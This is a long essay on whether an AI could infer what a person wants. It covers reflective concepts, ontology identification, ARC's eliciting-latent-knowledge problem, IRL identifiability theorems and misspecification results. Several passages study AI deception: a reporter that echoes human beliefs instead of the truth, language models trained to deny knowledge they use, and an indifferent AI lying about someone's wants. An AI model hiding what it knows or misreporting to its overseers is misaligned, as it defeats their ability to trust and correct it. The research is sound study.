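The opponent's most specific objection was that predicting a document's next word would give an AI little reason to learn where the document is stored. An AI that did know such things would have "accidental omniscience", which is a different problem from having alien concepts. It would also fail obviously on new data, and the company selling it would lose money until it fixed the fault.

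These objections work fairly well against the computer memory, but less well against a rule that keeps giving sensible answers in ordinary life. Suppose Nadia has approved or rejected 500 journeys by reading descriptions on her phone. The AI may have learned which journeys she would accept, or it may have learned which descriptions she would accept. These give different answers when a description leaves out something she would mind, and no one is likely to notice the difference because the journey looked fine on her phone.

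In both examples the AI already has the information it needs, but training tied its output to something else. One commenter pointed out that an AI able to simulate a philosopher at the level of quantum fields could put any moral dilemma to the simulation and hear his answer. Someone would still have to get the AI to run the right simulation, but it would know the philosopher just as well.

Another commenter doubted that an AI could have concepts with no connection to ours and also be dangerous soon. Such an AI could not understand our physics books, so it would have to redo centuries of experiments, which take time however fast it thinks. If it understood enough of our concepts to use our science, it would probably understand our values too. This is a good argument against the most extreme case. But an AI might find physics much easier to learn from us than values, because electrons would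 be the same if people had never existed.

### Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

Yudkowsky calls a concept *reflective* if its boundary depends partly on the workings of the mind that uses it. His example is "easy to understand". A textbook page is easy for people because of what they can remember and what tires them, not because it is easy in itself. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might have no such thing as effort, and so no concept of easiness. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them, or by whether it can predict them at all. He adds that "easy to understand" might be general enough that an AI would have some equivalent anyway.

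Participants listed "appealing" as another reflective concept, and "apple" and "gluon" as concepts that are not reflective. Yudkowsky thinks that human values are heavily reflective, and that most people miss this because they treat the boundaries of their concepts as features of the world. Much of what people want concerns their own feelings, such as being delighted or not being in pain, and they also want some control over their futures. Whether an evening alone with a book counts as lonely for Nadia, for example, depends on Nadia. By contrast, a robot built to reduce the amount of blue in the universe would have hardly any reflective goals.

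Yudkowsky took a stronger position in his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, which Wentworth quotes, describing an AI's thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In 2024 he expected some overlap on the parts of the world that a mind only predicts, less on what it can do with things, and least on concepts that involve the mind itself.

An objector replied that facts about Nadia's mind are still facts. If people met an intelligent alien species, they could learn what it found easy, what it valued and what it considered ethical, without sharing any of its feelings. People usually understand one another by imagining themselves in the other person's place, but an AI need not. Similarly, a colour-blind decorator can learn which paints his customers call red by asking them or using an instrument, though he cannot see the difference.

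The decorator does have a disadvantage when a new pigment comes on the market. His customers know at a glance whether it is red, but he has to ask somebody or consult a theory of their eyes. Nadia's sister has the same advantage over an AI when Nadia faces something new. She can imagine it and notice how she feels, which is quite a good guide to how Nadia will feel because they are built alike. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are similar, and hardly at all because the world comes divided into natural categories. If so, the AI has to learn from evidence what the sister gets from her own brain. The AI may eventually learn it better, since the sister can be wrong to assume that Nadia feels as she does. But where there is no evidence, the AI is more likely than the sister to be badly wrong.

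One participant asked whether two people also have this problem with each other, since no two brains are the same. They do to a small degree, such as when someone plans a surprise party for a shy friend. The participants did not settle how much an AI must differ from a person before the difference causes serious trouble.

Wentworth replied to Yudkowsky about a year and a half later, during LessWrong's review of posts from 2024. He thought an AI obviously would not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way a person does. But he thought an AI that models people may still need the concept of what is easy *for a human*, and that other kinds of mind might form the same concept for the same purpose, though he was not confident of this. He concluded that we cannot guess how an AI will use such concepts from how we use them ourselves. People could still rely on these concepts to align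 an AI, as long as they did not expect it to care about them automatically.

Wentworth also said that he mainly wants to use strong AI for science and engineering, which require few reflective concepts. That may be a reason to worry less about such concepts in practice, but it does not help an AI that has to find out what Nadia wants. His distinction between having a feeling and having a concept of someone else's feeling does help, because an AI needs only the concept to know that Nadia would be lonely.

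### When a better theory drops the terms of a goal

Del Rivo gives paperclips and people as examples of things we might want to be sure an AI's ontology includes. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding such things among an AI's concepts, or adding them. The problem becomes harder if the AI keeps improving its theory of the world, because the new theory may no longer include the terms someone used to state the AI's goal.

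Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers agents that assign a value to each state in a simple model of the world and then replace the model with a better one. The old values do not apply to the new states. De Blanc proposed matching the states of the two models by probabilities, chosen so that matched states behave as similarly as possible, and giving each new state the average value of the old states it matches.

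Suppose an AI looking after Nadia's father starts with a model in which he is either healthy (value 1) or ill (value 0). After it learns about germs, its new model includes a state in which he is infected but has no symptoms. If this state behaves mostly like the old "healthy" and a little like the old "ill", the match might be 0.8 to 0.2, which gives the new state a value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The method always produces a number, but the number reflects how the states behave, not what anyone cares about, so 0.8 is much too high if her father is about to visit a newborn grandchild.

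Some terms survive a change of theory better than others. A former MIRI researcher recalled thinking that ontology identification was hard and critical, while Yudkowsky was more optimistic because an idea such as carbon atoms in a diamond is stable and would remain in a better theory. A commenter suggested that kindness might be much harder to carry over than carbon.

In a 2020 post, *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth argued that what a person values depends on hidden variables in her own picture of the world. Nadia wants her father to be well, not just to read cheerful messages from him. She prefers the action with the highest expected utility, where utility depends on how he really is, as she conceives of it. An AI trying to help her has to find whatever in its own model corresponds to that hidden variable. Using the messages instead would be a mistake, even though they are the only part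 of this that Nadia observes.

Her father should pose no great difficulty, since any good model of the world will contain him. But a person's picture of the world can include things that do not exist. Suppose Nadia lights a candle every November because she wants her grandmother's spirit to be at peace. If there are no spirits, the AI cannot bring this about. It might keep Nadia believing that the spirit is at peace, although she would hate to be fooled. Or it might help her honour her grandmother's memory, if it thinks that is what the wish is really about. The AI could know everything Nadia believes and feels about the candle and still have no fact that determines which of these she wants.

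An AI that looked for wants in its own best theory of people might also find too many. Steiner gave the example of an AI that concludes he wants to emit carbon dioxide because he does so reliably. He came to think that the AI might need a separate model for identifying wants, built from concepts that make ordinary human matters simple to describe, even though that model would make worse predictions.

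### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The report is about how people could get an AI to tell them what it knows when they cannot check the answer. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by controlling the doors and other machinery. It chooses its actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show.

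A thief might take the diamond and fix a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's internal state would then contain the information that the diamond is gone, since the AI needs this to predict what happens next. So the researchers add a *reporter*, software that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on example questions that people have already answered.

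They hope to get what ARC calls a *direct translator*, a reporter that translates what the AI knows into English. But they might get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | People's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
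| A thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hangs up a picture | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose the training data contain 990 examples like those in the top two rows. Both reporters get all 990 right, so training favours neither. Suppose the data also include ten examples in which a thief hung up a picture and nobody noticed. People have marked these "yes", so the direct translator scores 990 out of 1,000 and the human simulator scores 1,000. Training now favours the human simulator, which repeats people's mistakes.

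Having experts check every example with better instruments would remove some wrong answers, but a human simulator could learn to output what the experts would believe, and a cleverer thief could fool them too. ARC also doubted that it was safe to assume the direct translator is simpler and that training will therefore find it first. The translation gets longer the further the AI's concepts are from ours, while the human simulator only has to model how people draw conclusions. If the AI models the world as atoms and has no concept of a diamond, the simulator might be simpler.

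A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined the pharaoh Khufu asking a traveller from our time about the harvest. The traveller might be executed if he explained it using the chemistry of the air and the tilt of the earth, so he says that the sun god Ra will provide. If Khufu could look into the traveller's brain, he would find the idea of Ra active, as he expected, and conclude that they understood each other.

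Researchers have since tested parts of the problem on real language models. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2024), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name Bob appeared in the text. They then looked for the right answer using *probes*, simple statistical rules applied to a model's internal numbers. The models were worse at separating true from false when Bob's name appeared, and the best probing method recovered 89% of that loss, or 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

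Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a more discouraging result in late 2023. They found that methods for finding a model's knowledge without using any correct answers tend to pick out whatever feature is most prominent. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, a well-known method often picked out Alice's opinion. This resembles ARC's human simulator, with Alice as the human.

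In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as that the user was a woman, while denying that they knew it. Several techniques helped an investigator guess the secret. One of the most effective was writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model finish it.

These experiments show that a language model's internal state can contain a correct answer that the model does not give, and that people can sometimes recover it. But the researchers knew the right answers, so they could tell which methods had worked. ARC's problem concerns questions whose answers nobody can check, and no published method is known to solve it.

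Recognising a concept inside a model is also harder than it looks. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, a researcher who worked on OpenAI's paper about the internal features of GPT-4 described a unit in GPT-2, an earlier model, that seemed to respond to the word "stop". It turned out to respond to phrases such as "don't stop" and "won't stop", and most uses of the word did not activate it.

If a general method for solving ARC's problem existed, one could perhaps apply it repeatedly. Suppose it takes a reporter that is right about easy questions and produces one that is also right about a few hard ones. One could then count those hard questions as easy and use the method again to reach harder ones. A reader of *implications of automated ontology identification* asked why answering a few hard questions must lead to unlimited improvement. The reply was that anyone who thinks it need not must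 reject one of three claims, and that none is easy to reject without also giving up on automatic ontology identification.

The repetition helps only if each new question has a right answer. The diamond is either in the vault or not, whatever anybody believes. A perfect reporter could therefore tell Nadia how dangerous her drive is, or whether her sister will still live nearby in five years. But if nothing about Nadia settles whether she wants to move, the reporter has no hidden answer to translate and should say so.

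### Understanding a concept and finding it mistaken

The participant who thought that an AI would need different concepts to predict better than people compared such an AI to an adult listening to a child. A four-year-old may divide the world into good people and evil people, and conclude that the government does bad things because there are evil people in it and that good people should replace them. An adult can follow this reasoning and predict what the child will say next, while thinking that it has little to do with how governments work. A superintelligent AI might find our ideas about what we want just as easy to follow and just as mistaken.

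This participant thought that very powerful AIs would arrive at similar models of the world, because those models predict best, and that these models would all be unlike ours. Ozziegooen thought that an AI that understood our concepts and also had better ones sounded like good news. The participant agreed that it would be, other things being equal.

How much a mistake in the concept would matter depends on what kind of mistake it is. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and when they found a better theory they concluded that phlogiston didn't exist. They also once thought heat was a fluid, but after learning that it was the motion of particles they kept talking about heat, because most of what people had said about it was still true. Yudkowsky recommends treating values the way chemists treated heat where possible, which he calls *rescuing* the utility function.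 When a better theory leaves no place for something we cared about, we should identify what mattered to us about it and find that in the new theory.

The adult can do this for the child. His wish to replace the evil people is probably a wish for people to stop getting hurt, and she can help with that. Other rescues are less certain. Suppose Nadia wants to remain the same person after she moves, and the AI knows that "the same person" lumps together having the same body, memories and cares. It can tell her which of these the move will change, but it cannot discover which one she meant if she never distinguished them.

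The concept of an overall want may turn out to refer to something real, as heat did, or to nothing, as phlogiston did. An AI could find that Nadia's brain contains something close enough to a single ranking of her options for us to keep the concept. It could also find many separate systems that take turns controlling what she does and says, with nothing that ranks her options overall. In the second case, the AI would know more about her wants than she does, including that her question about what she wants overall wrongly assumes such a ranking exists.

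Even then, the AI would have reason to keep using the concept in ordinary cases where it predicts well, much as the child's idea of an evil person may be good enough for deciding whom to avoid in the playground.

### Knowing what people want and wanting it

The participant who gave the example of the child then distinguished an AI that can predict how people would rate an outcome by their own concepts from one that has the goal of bringing about outcomes people would rate highly. He expected nearly any powerful AI to have the predictive ability, because accurate predictions are useful for almost everything, including manipulating people. Giving an AI the goal takes further work, and it may be that nobody knows how to do it. As an example, he said he knows his neighbour would be very happy to get $10,000 from him, but the neighbour has no way of making him want to hand it over.

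In a 2013 post about the genie, Bensinger responded to people who thought that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would be too clever to misunderstand its instructions. Bensinger agreed that it would understand them, but argued that understanding what its programmers meant would give it no reason to act accordingly unless they had already built in that aim. They would have to do this while the AI was still too ignorant to grasp what they meant. By the time it understood, it might have other goals and no wish to change them.

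One commenter in 2024 found this less persuasive than it used to be, because language models learn human concepts before developers turn them into agents. A developer could then try to direct the agent towards a concept it already has. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that developers do not know how to do this reliably, because training rewards behaviour and many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. They compare this to the human taste for sweet things, which evolved because sugar supplied energy. People now also enjoy the sweetener sucralose, even after they learn that it supplies almost no energy.

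None of this counts against the claim that a superintelligent AI could learn what Nadia wants better than people do, because that claim is not about the AI's goals. In most stories where an indifferent AI defeats people, it has to know them well enough to predict what they would believe and overlook.

Indifference does make an AI's knowledge harder to test. An AI that did not care about Nadia might lie about what she wants when that suited it, so wrong answers would not prove that it was ignorant. But caring about her would not give it knowledge it lacked. Nadia's great-aunt loves her and has given her a scented candle every birthday for eleven years, not knowing that the smell gives Nadia a headache.

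## Whether behaviour and brain facts can pin down what a person wants

Nadia's great-aunt could have learned about the headaches by watching Nadia, who lights the candle when her great-aunt visits and blows it out after each visit. A superintelligent AI could watch far more of Nadia's life than any relative does, and might one day be able to examine her brain. Steiner thinks several accounts of what Nadia wants would still fit the evidence, partly because of a theorem about inferring goals from behaviour.

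### Working backwards from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number to each act in each situation, and a system learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise.

Suppose Nadia walks home from the station along the High Street, which takes twelve minutes, although the canal path takes nine. If she is choosing the best route, either something on the High Street is worth three minutes to her or something about the canal puts her off. On Mondays, when the High Street bakery is shut, she takes the canal path, so the bakery is probably the reason. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that watching the same agent in enough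 different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity. Other ambiguities remain but do no harm. For example, doubling every reward leaves Nadia's ranking of the routes unchanged.

The method needs a rule that connects wants to acts. The simplest rule is that people always choose the best option. A common alternative, *Boltzmann rationality*, is that they choose better options more often. The probability of an option is then proportional to e<sup>βu</sup>, where u is its value and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. If the High Street is better by 1 unit and β is 1, Nadia takes it with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%.

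This rule treats mistakes as random slips, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. That error would not matter to an engineer who only wanted a machine to imitate the smoker.

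### A planner and a reward

Let π be what Nadia would do in every situation she could face. Armstrong and Mindermann write p(R) = π, where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her good sense and all her biases. Armstrong and Mindermann also suppose that the observer already knows π perfectly, so watching her further cannot help. The observer only has to find the right planner and reward function.

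Suppose all Nadia ever does is walk to the shops when it is dry and take the bus when it rains. At least three accounts of what she wants fit this behaviour.

| Account | Rewards when dry | Rewards in rain | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Walk 3, bus 1 | Walk −2, bus 1 | Picks the highest reward |
| Reversed | Walk −3, bus −1 | Walk 2, bus −1 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Built-in | Walk 0, bus 0 | Walk 0, bus 0 | Walks when dry and takes the bus in rain, whatever the rewards |

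On the sensible account, Nadia enjoys a walk and dislikes getting wet. On the reversed account, she loves getting wet but always chooses what she likes least. On the built-in account, she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. If an AI accepted the reversed account and planned better than it thinks Nadia does, it would try to help her by sending her out on foot in the rain.

No amount of behaviour could rule out any reward function, because for every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly what Nadia does. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever an AI does when it cannot rule out any reward function, its loss under some candidate reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

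### Why simplicity does not settle it

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that this method does not work for inferring what a person wants.

They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the simplest planner and reward that fit Nadia's behaviour take 1,000,000 bits. Adding a short instruction, "apply this planner to this reward", turns them into a program for her behaviour. A second instruction turns that program into a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever its reward, and a third supplies a reward of zero. If the three instructions take 300 bits in total, the account with her behaviour built into the planner needs at most 1,000,300 bits, so it is almost as simple as the simplest account.

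Similar instructions produce an account on which Nadia is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever she would in fact do and 0 for anything else. On this account she never makes a mistake, because all she wants is to do what she does. Reversing this account's planner and reward gives another account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann call these two accounts and the built-in one *degenerate*. Reversing a sensible account in the same way adds only two minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell a sensible account from its opposite either.

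The theorem assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which those extra instructions are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true account of Nadia is the single digit 0 and every other account is extremely long. No agreed definition of "reasonable" rules this out, but the language's designer would already have to know the true account.

Other measures of simplicity do not seem to help. If running time counts as well as length, the built-in account still does well, since running it takes barely longer than computing Nadia's behaviour. A rule that the planner and the reward be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate accounts above, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other degenerate accounts would satisfy it, because complexity can be divided between planner and reward in whatever proportion the rule requires.

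The theorem leaves open whether the true account is also among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is not, but call this a conjecture. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affects how much she will pay for something. A full account of Nadia would have to say how much of what she pays for chocolate is due to anchoring and how much to liking it, and her behaviour alone does not show this. They also point out that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

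If the conjecture is true, preferring simplicity favours degenerate accounts over the true one. A standard way to apply the preference is to halve an account's initial probability for each extra bit, so an account that needed 1,000 more bits than a degenerate one would start out 2<sup>1000</sup> times less probable. If the conjecture is false, the accounts are roughly equal in simplicity, so the preference still does not single out the true one.

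The built-in account need not be a theory of how Nadia works, though it sounds absurd as one. The shortest program for her behaviour may well contain one part that ranks outcomes and another that works out how to reach them. Under the built-in account, both parts together can count as a planner. So favouring simplicity might lead an AI to the right machinery without helping it identify which part is a want.

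### The assumptions people bring

The theorem applies to human observers as much as to AI systems, yet people judge one another's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples of such assumptions: a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and this is not a good thing; moral values matter more than tastes; and a person would want to be rid of her unconscious prejudices. They compare these assumptions to labels on some of the data in machine learning, and think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

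An AI might not need anyone to write the list, because it could pick up the assumptions by learning from enough human writing. Novels, letters and advice columns are full of remarks that label acts as mistakes or as insincere, such as "he regretted it at once" and "she only said yes to be polite". Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer without such labels, so it gives no reason to think that an AI must be worse than Nadia's sister at judging what Nadia wants.

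But the labels sometimes conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI that learned from all these people could predict how each group would interpret Nadia, but it could not learn from the labels which group was right.

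Armstrong's later plan for combining partial preferences would take more of its assumptions from the person herself. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes the plan this way: the AI would start with her preferences about preferences, work down to her ordinary ones, and update its procedure after each level, though somebody would still have to choose the first procedure.

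### What evolution adds

An AI could also use what it knows about evolution, but Steiner seems right that this cannot supply the first interpretation of anyone's wants. Natural selection favoured Nadia's ancestors for what they did, whatever their reasons. An ancestor who wanted to avoid snakes and planned well would have left as many descendants as one who wanted to be bitten and always did the opposite of what she wanted, unless one kind of brain used more energy than the other. Evolutionary history therefore mostly adds evidence about behaviour, and the same theorem applies.

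A more ambitious idea is to treat apparent biases as good ways for a limited brain to pursue its goals in the environment where it evolved. If this worked, an observer could learn what the human planner is like and use that to infer the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely hard in practice. They also object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false. For example, the assumption would wrongly imply that a woman who takes the contraceptive pill for twenty years is mistaken about how many children she wants.

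Evolutionary history is more useful once an observer assumes that people generally try to get what they want. It can then explain why people fear snakes more than cars, even though cars kill far more people in most countries. That gives the observer some reason to treat Nadia's ease with driving as a blind spot. But the same history would also explain why a salesman's pictures of crashes frightened her into buying a safer car than she needed. Evolutionary history therefore gives some support to both readings of her, and the observer still has to weigh one mistake against the other.

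### Looking inside the head

Facts about the brain seem more promising, because two people can behave identically for different reasons.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think she will win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and think he has the tens because he is so confident. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two goals are exact opposites in this hand.

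Suppose Alice is a computer program whose code we can read. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. We could then tell that the first version wants money, while the second is trying to lose because she is pursuing Bob. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if we are sure that a variable with a name like "chance of winning" represents that. The parts of a human brain have no labels showing what they represent.

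Armstrong developed the point in a later post, *Learning human preferences*. He distinguishes knowing what an agent does in every situation (*black-box* knowledge) from knowing the mechanism inside it (*white-box* knowledge). *Structured white-box* knowledge also includes what each part of the mechanism is for, such as which part holds beliefs and which holds preferences. He thinks that favouring simple explanations works very well for inferring the mechanism from behaviour, but poorly for inferring what each part of the mechanism is for.

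Suppose the mechanism has two parts that receive information from the senses and pass their results to a third part, which selects an act. We could label the first two parts "beliefs" and "preferences" in either order, and a diagram of the mechanism would look the same. We could also shrink both to wires and treat everything else as the part that selects acts. That labelling is even simpler, because we don't have to say where one part ends and the next begins. It is the built-in account again, applied to the mechanism.

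To exclude labellings like these, Armstrong would add assumptions about preferences, such as that they change more slowly than beliefs and that a sudden change in them usually accompanies a personal crisis. With enough such assumptions, perhaps only something that is clearly a preference would fit, but he does not know how many it would take. In the pessimistic case, beliefs, preferences and biases are so mixed up in the brain that even a long list of examples would not separate them.

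Some of Armstrong's readers thought he had made the problem look harder than it is. One applied the argument from prediction to ice hockey, where the teams change ends after the first period. Someone who models each team as wanting the puck in a particular net can predict the second period by changing only which net each team wants. Armstrong replied that people naturally separate goals from the rest of a mind and an AI might not, but he agreed that the question was worth investigating empirically.

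Another reader asked what would follow if no part of the mechanism corresponded to preferences. Preferences might instead be something that onlookers calculate from many parts at once, as a country's average income is calculated from many people's incomes. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent. A country's average income is still a fact, but only once someone has specified how to calculate it.

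I think brain facts can tell us something about what a person wants with little interpretation, but I doubt they will end the argument. A neuroscientist who assumes only that people's choices tend to serve their wants can reject the reversed account, and can then learn a great deal. She might find that Nadia never thinks about the risk when reaching for her car keys, which would count against the idea that Nadia has weighed it. But she might also find that one group of cells gives Nadia's death a weight of 100,000 when Nadia shops for a car, and that another gives it 10,000 when Nadia decides how to get to work. We would then know exactly how both choices came about, but not which weight reflects what Nadia wants overall.

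### Estimating wants and biases together

Researchers who try to infer wants in practice have to add assumptions, and Evans and colleagues do this by listing in advance the mistakes a person may make. Their simulated people can hold false beliefs. They can also discount the future *hyperbolically*, so that a payoff d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where k measures impatience. If k is 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person offered $100 now takes it. But $100 after 30 days is worth 100/31, or about $3.23, and $110 after 31 days is worth 110/32, or about $3.44. The same person therefore plans a month ahead to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind when the day comes.

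In one example from Evans and colleagues, a person sets out for a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the same shop was nearer to where she started, so her route was inefficient whichever place she preferred. Their program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error, and calculates how likely she would be to take this route under each one. If she is assumed to know where everything is, two explanations remain. Either she acts very erratically, or she prefers the cafe and failed to foresee the temptation. In the second case, she cannot prefer the cafe by much, or she would have walked past the doughnut shop.

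False beliefs make more explanations possible. A different person takes a long route to the cafe. She may be avoiding the doughnuts, but if her route passes a noodle shop that has closed, she may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was still open.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's explanations with people's. They told 120 volunteers that the walker knew the area and showed them earlier trips that suggested she liked the cafe. The volunteers rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the best explanation of each route. Other volunteers saw the routes without this background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for one route and 40 for the other. The program and the volunteers agreed on the three leading explanations for each route.

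In a last experiment, 50 people watched someone choose the doughnuts twice and the cafe once. A program that ignored impatience would have concluded that she preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the cafe, and 27 of the 50 volunteers (54%) said she did. The two figures are close, but the volunteers were almost evenly divided. The experiment shows that a program can be uncertain in the same cases as people, but it cannot show that the program judges preferences better than they do, because the volunteers' judgement was the standard. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a different standard.

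Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid listing the biases. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner, assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because someone who always seeks a reward behaves just like someone who always avoids its opposite. So they added a further assumption. In one version, the AI knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks. In the other, it started with a planner trained to act rationally and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

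They tested this on twelve kinds of simulated people, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, who moved around small mazes with rewards in seven squares. The researchers measured how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect if it relied on the AI's guess about where the rewards were. They also measured how often the AI correctly predicted a person's moves after the walls had changed.

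| What the AI assumes about the planner | Reward collected, average of all twelve kinds | Moves predicted correctly, for a perfectly rational person |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% | 61% |
| Rational with random errors | 80% | 60% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 90% | 62% |
| Learned, starting from near-rational | 86% | 64% |
| Learned, with no starting assumption | 3% | 72% |

The bottom row is what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without a starting assumption, the AI best predicted what the person would do but learned almost nothing about what the person wanted. The two learned planners that had some help did better than the two fixed assumptions.

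Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because their networks planned badly. When the simulated person was perfectly rational, an AI given an exact planning method instead of a network recovered 98% of the reward, compared with 86% or 87% for the learned planners. But when the person made random errors, it recovered only about 9%, because the exact method had no way to account for errors. Better networks might improve the learned planners' results, but none of these tests involved a real person, whose rewards nobody could have looked up to check the AI's answer.

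### How far a small error can spread

A bias can even help an observer who knows about it work out what a person wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes someone standing near a hole, with two prizes beyond it. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever prize she prefers, so her choice doesn't show which one that is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the prize she likes better, so the observer can tell which one she prefers.

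Someone who assumes the wrong bias can badly misread what a person wants. Shah and colleagues imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but works through the night and still misses the deadline because he misjudged how long the work would take. An AI that attributed his behaviour to impatience might conclude that he enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that he could do it again.

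Nobody will ever have a perfect model of the human planner, so it matters how much a small error in the model affects the preferences an AI infers. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by the Oxford computer scientists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, shows that a wrong assumption about how erratic a person is doesn't change the inferred ranking of her options, provided the rest of the model is correct. Suppose Nadia takes the High Street 73% of the time. An AI that assumes β = 1 infers that the High Street is better by 1 unit. An AI that assumes β = 2, which means she is less erratic, infers a difference of 0.5 units, but it still infers that she prefers the High Street.

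Errors about how people value the future are much more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all possible ways of behaving identically, to 1, if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that if the AI is wrong about a person's discount rate by any amount, however small, the reward function it infers can be at least 0.5 from the true one, which is no better than picking one at random.

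For example, suppose that a pleasure tomorrow counts 0.90 times as much to Nadia as the same pleasure today, but the AI thinks the figure is 0.91. She goes to a party, which she enjoys by 1 unit and then forgets. On another explanation the AI considers, the party gives her 909 units of displeasure tonight and 1,000 units of pleasure tomorrow. At the AI's rate, this comes to 0.91 × 1,000 − 909 = 1, so it explains why she went just as well as the true explanation does. At her real rate, it comes to 900 − 909 = −9, and she should have stayed at home. If the AI's figure were 0.901, it could make the same mistake with larger amounts, such as 9,009 units of displeasure tonight and 10,000 units of pleasure tomorrow.

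Errors about how the world works, or how the person thinks it works, can be just as damaging. Skalse and Abate imagine someone on a slippery floor, where trying to go right takes her straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose each of these moves is worth 1 to her. An observer could equally well assume that going straight right is worth −1 and each diagonal is worth 2, since the average is still 1. But on a floor with good grip, where she would always go straight, she likes going right under the first account and hates it under the second. An AI that was wrong about which floor she had in mind could therefore infer the opposite of what she wants.

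Small errors about the behaviour itself also matter. Someone who very slightly prefers tea and someone who very slightly prefers coffee order the two drinks in nearly the same proportions over a year, so an observer with a limited record may confuse them. Skalse and Abate show that excluding nearly indifferent people would not remove the problem.

These results are about the worst case. Hardly anyone suffers 909 units at a party for the sake of the following day, and an AI that ruled out such rewards might infer Nadia's wants quite accurately. Skalse and Abate accept that a narrower range of candidate rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as it still includes the true one. But to narrow the range, somebody has to say which wants are plausible for a human being, and this is again a normative assumption. It is easy to make about parties but much harder to make about someone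 who gives up a career to enter a convent, because from outside she may look very much like a person making an enormous mistake.

Skalse and Abate also suggest combining inverse reinforcement learning with other sources of data. The obvious source is the person's own answers to questions. Nadia could tell the AI in a few seconds that she likes parties, and it could believe her without a theory of her discount rate. For less obvious wants, her answer may depend on how the AI words the question.

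## Experiments on whether a person's desires fit together

An attentive person who knows all the facts can still give opposite answers to the same question when it is asked in two ways. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed this with pairs of bets. In a typical pair, one bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

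### Choosing and pricing

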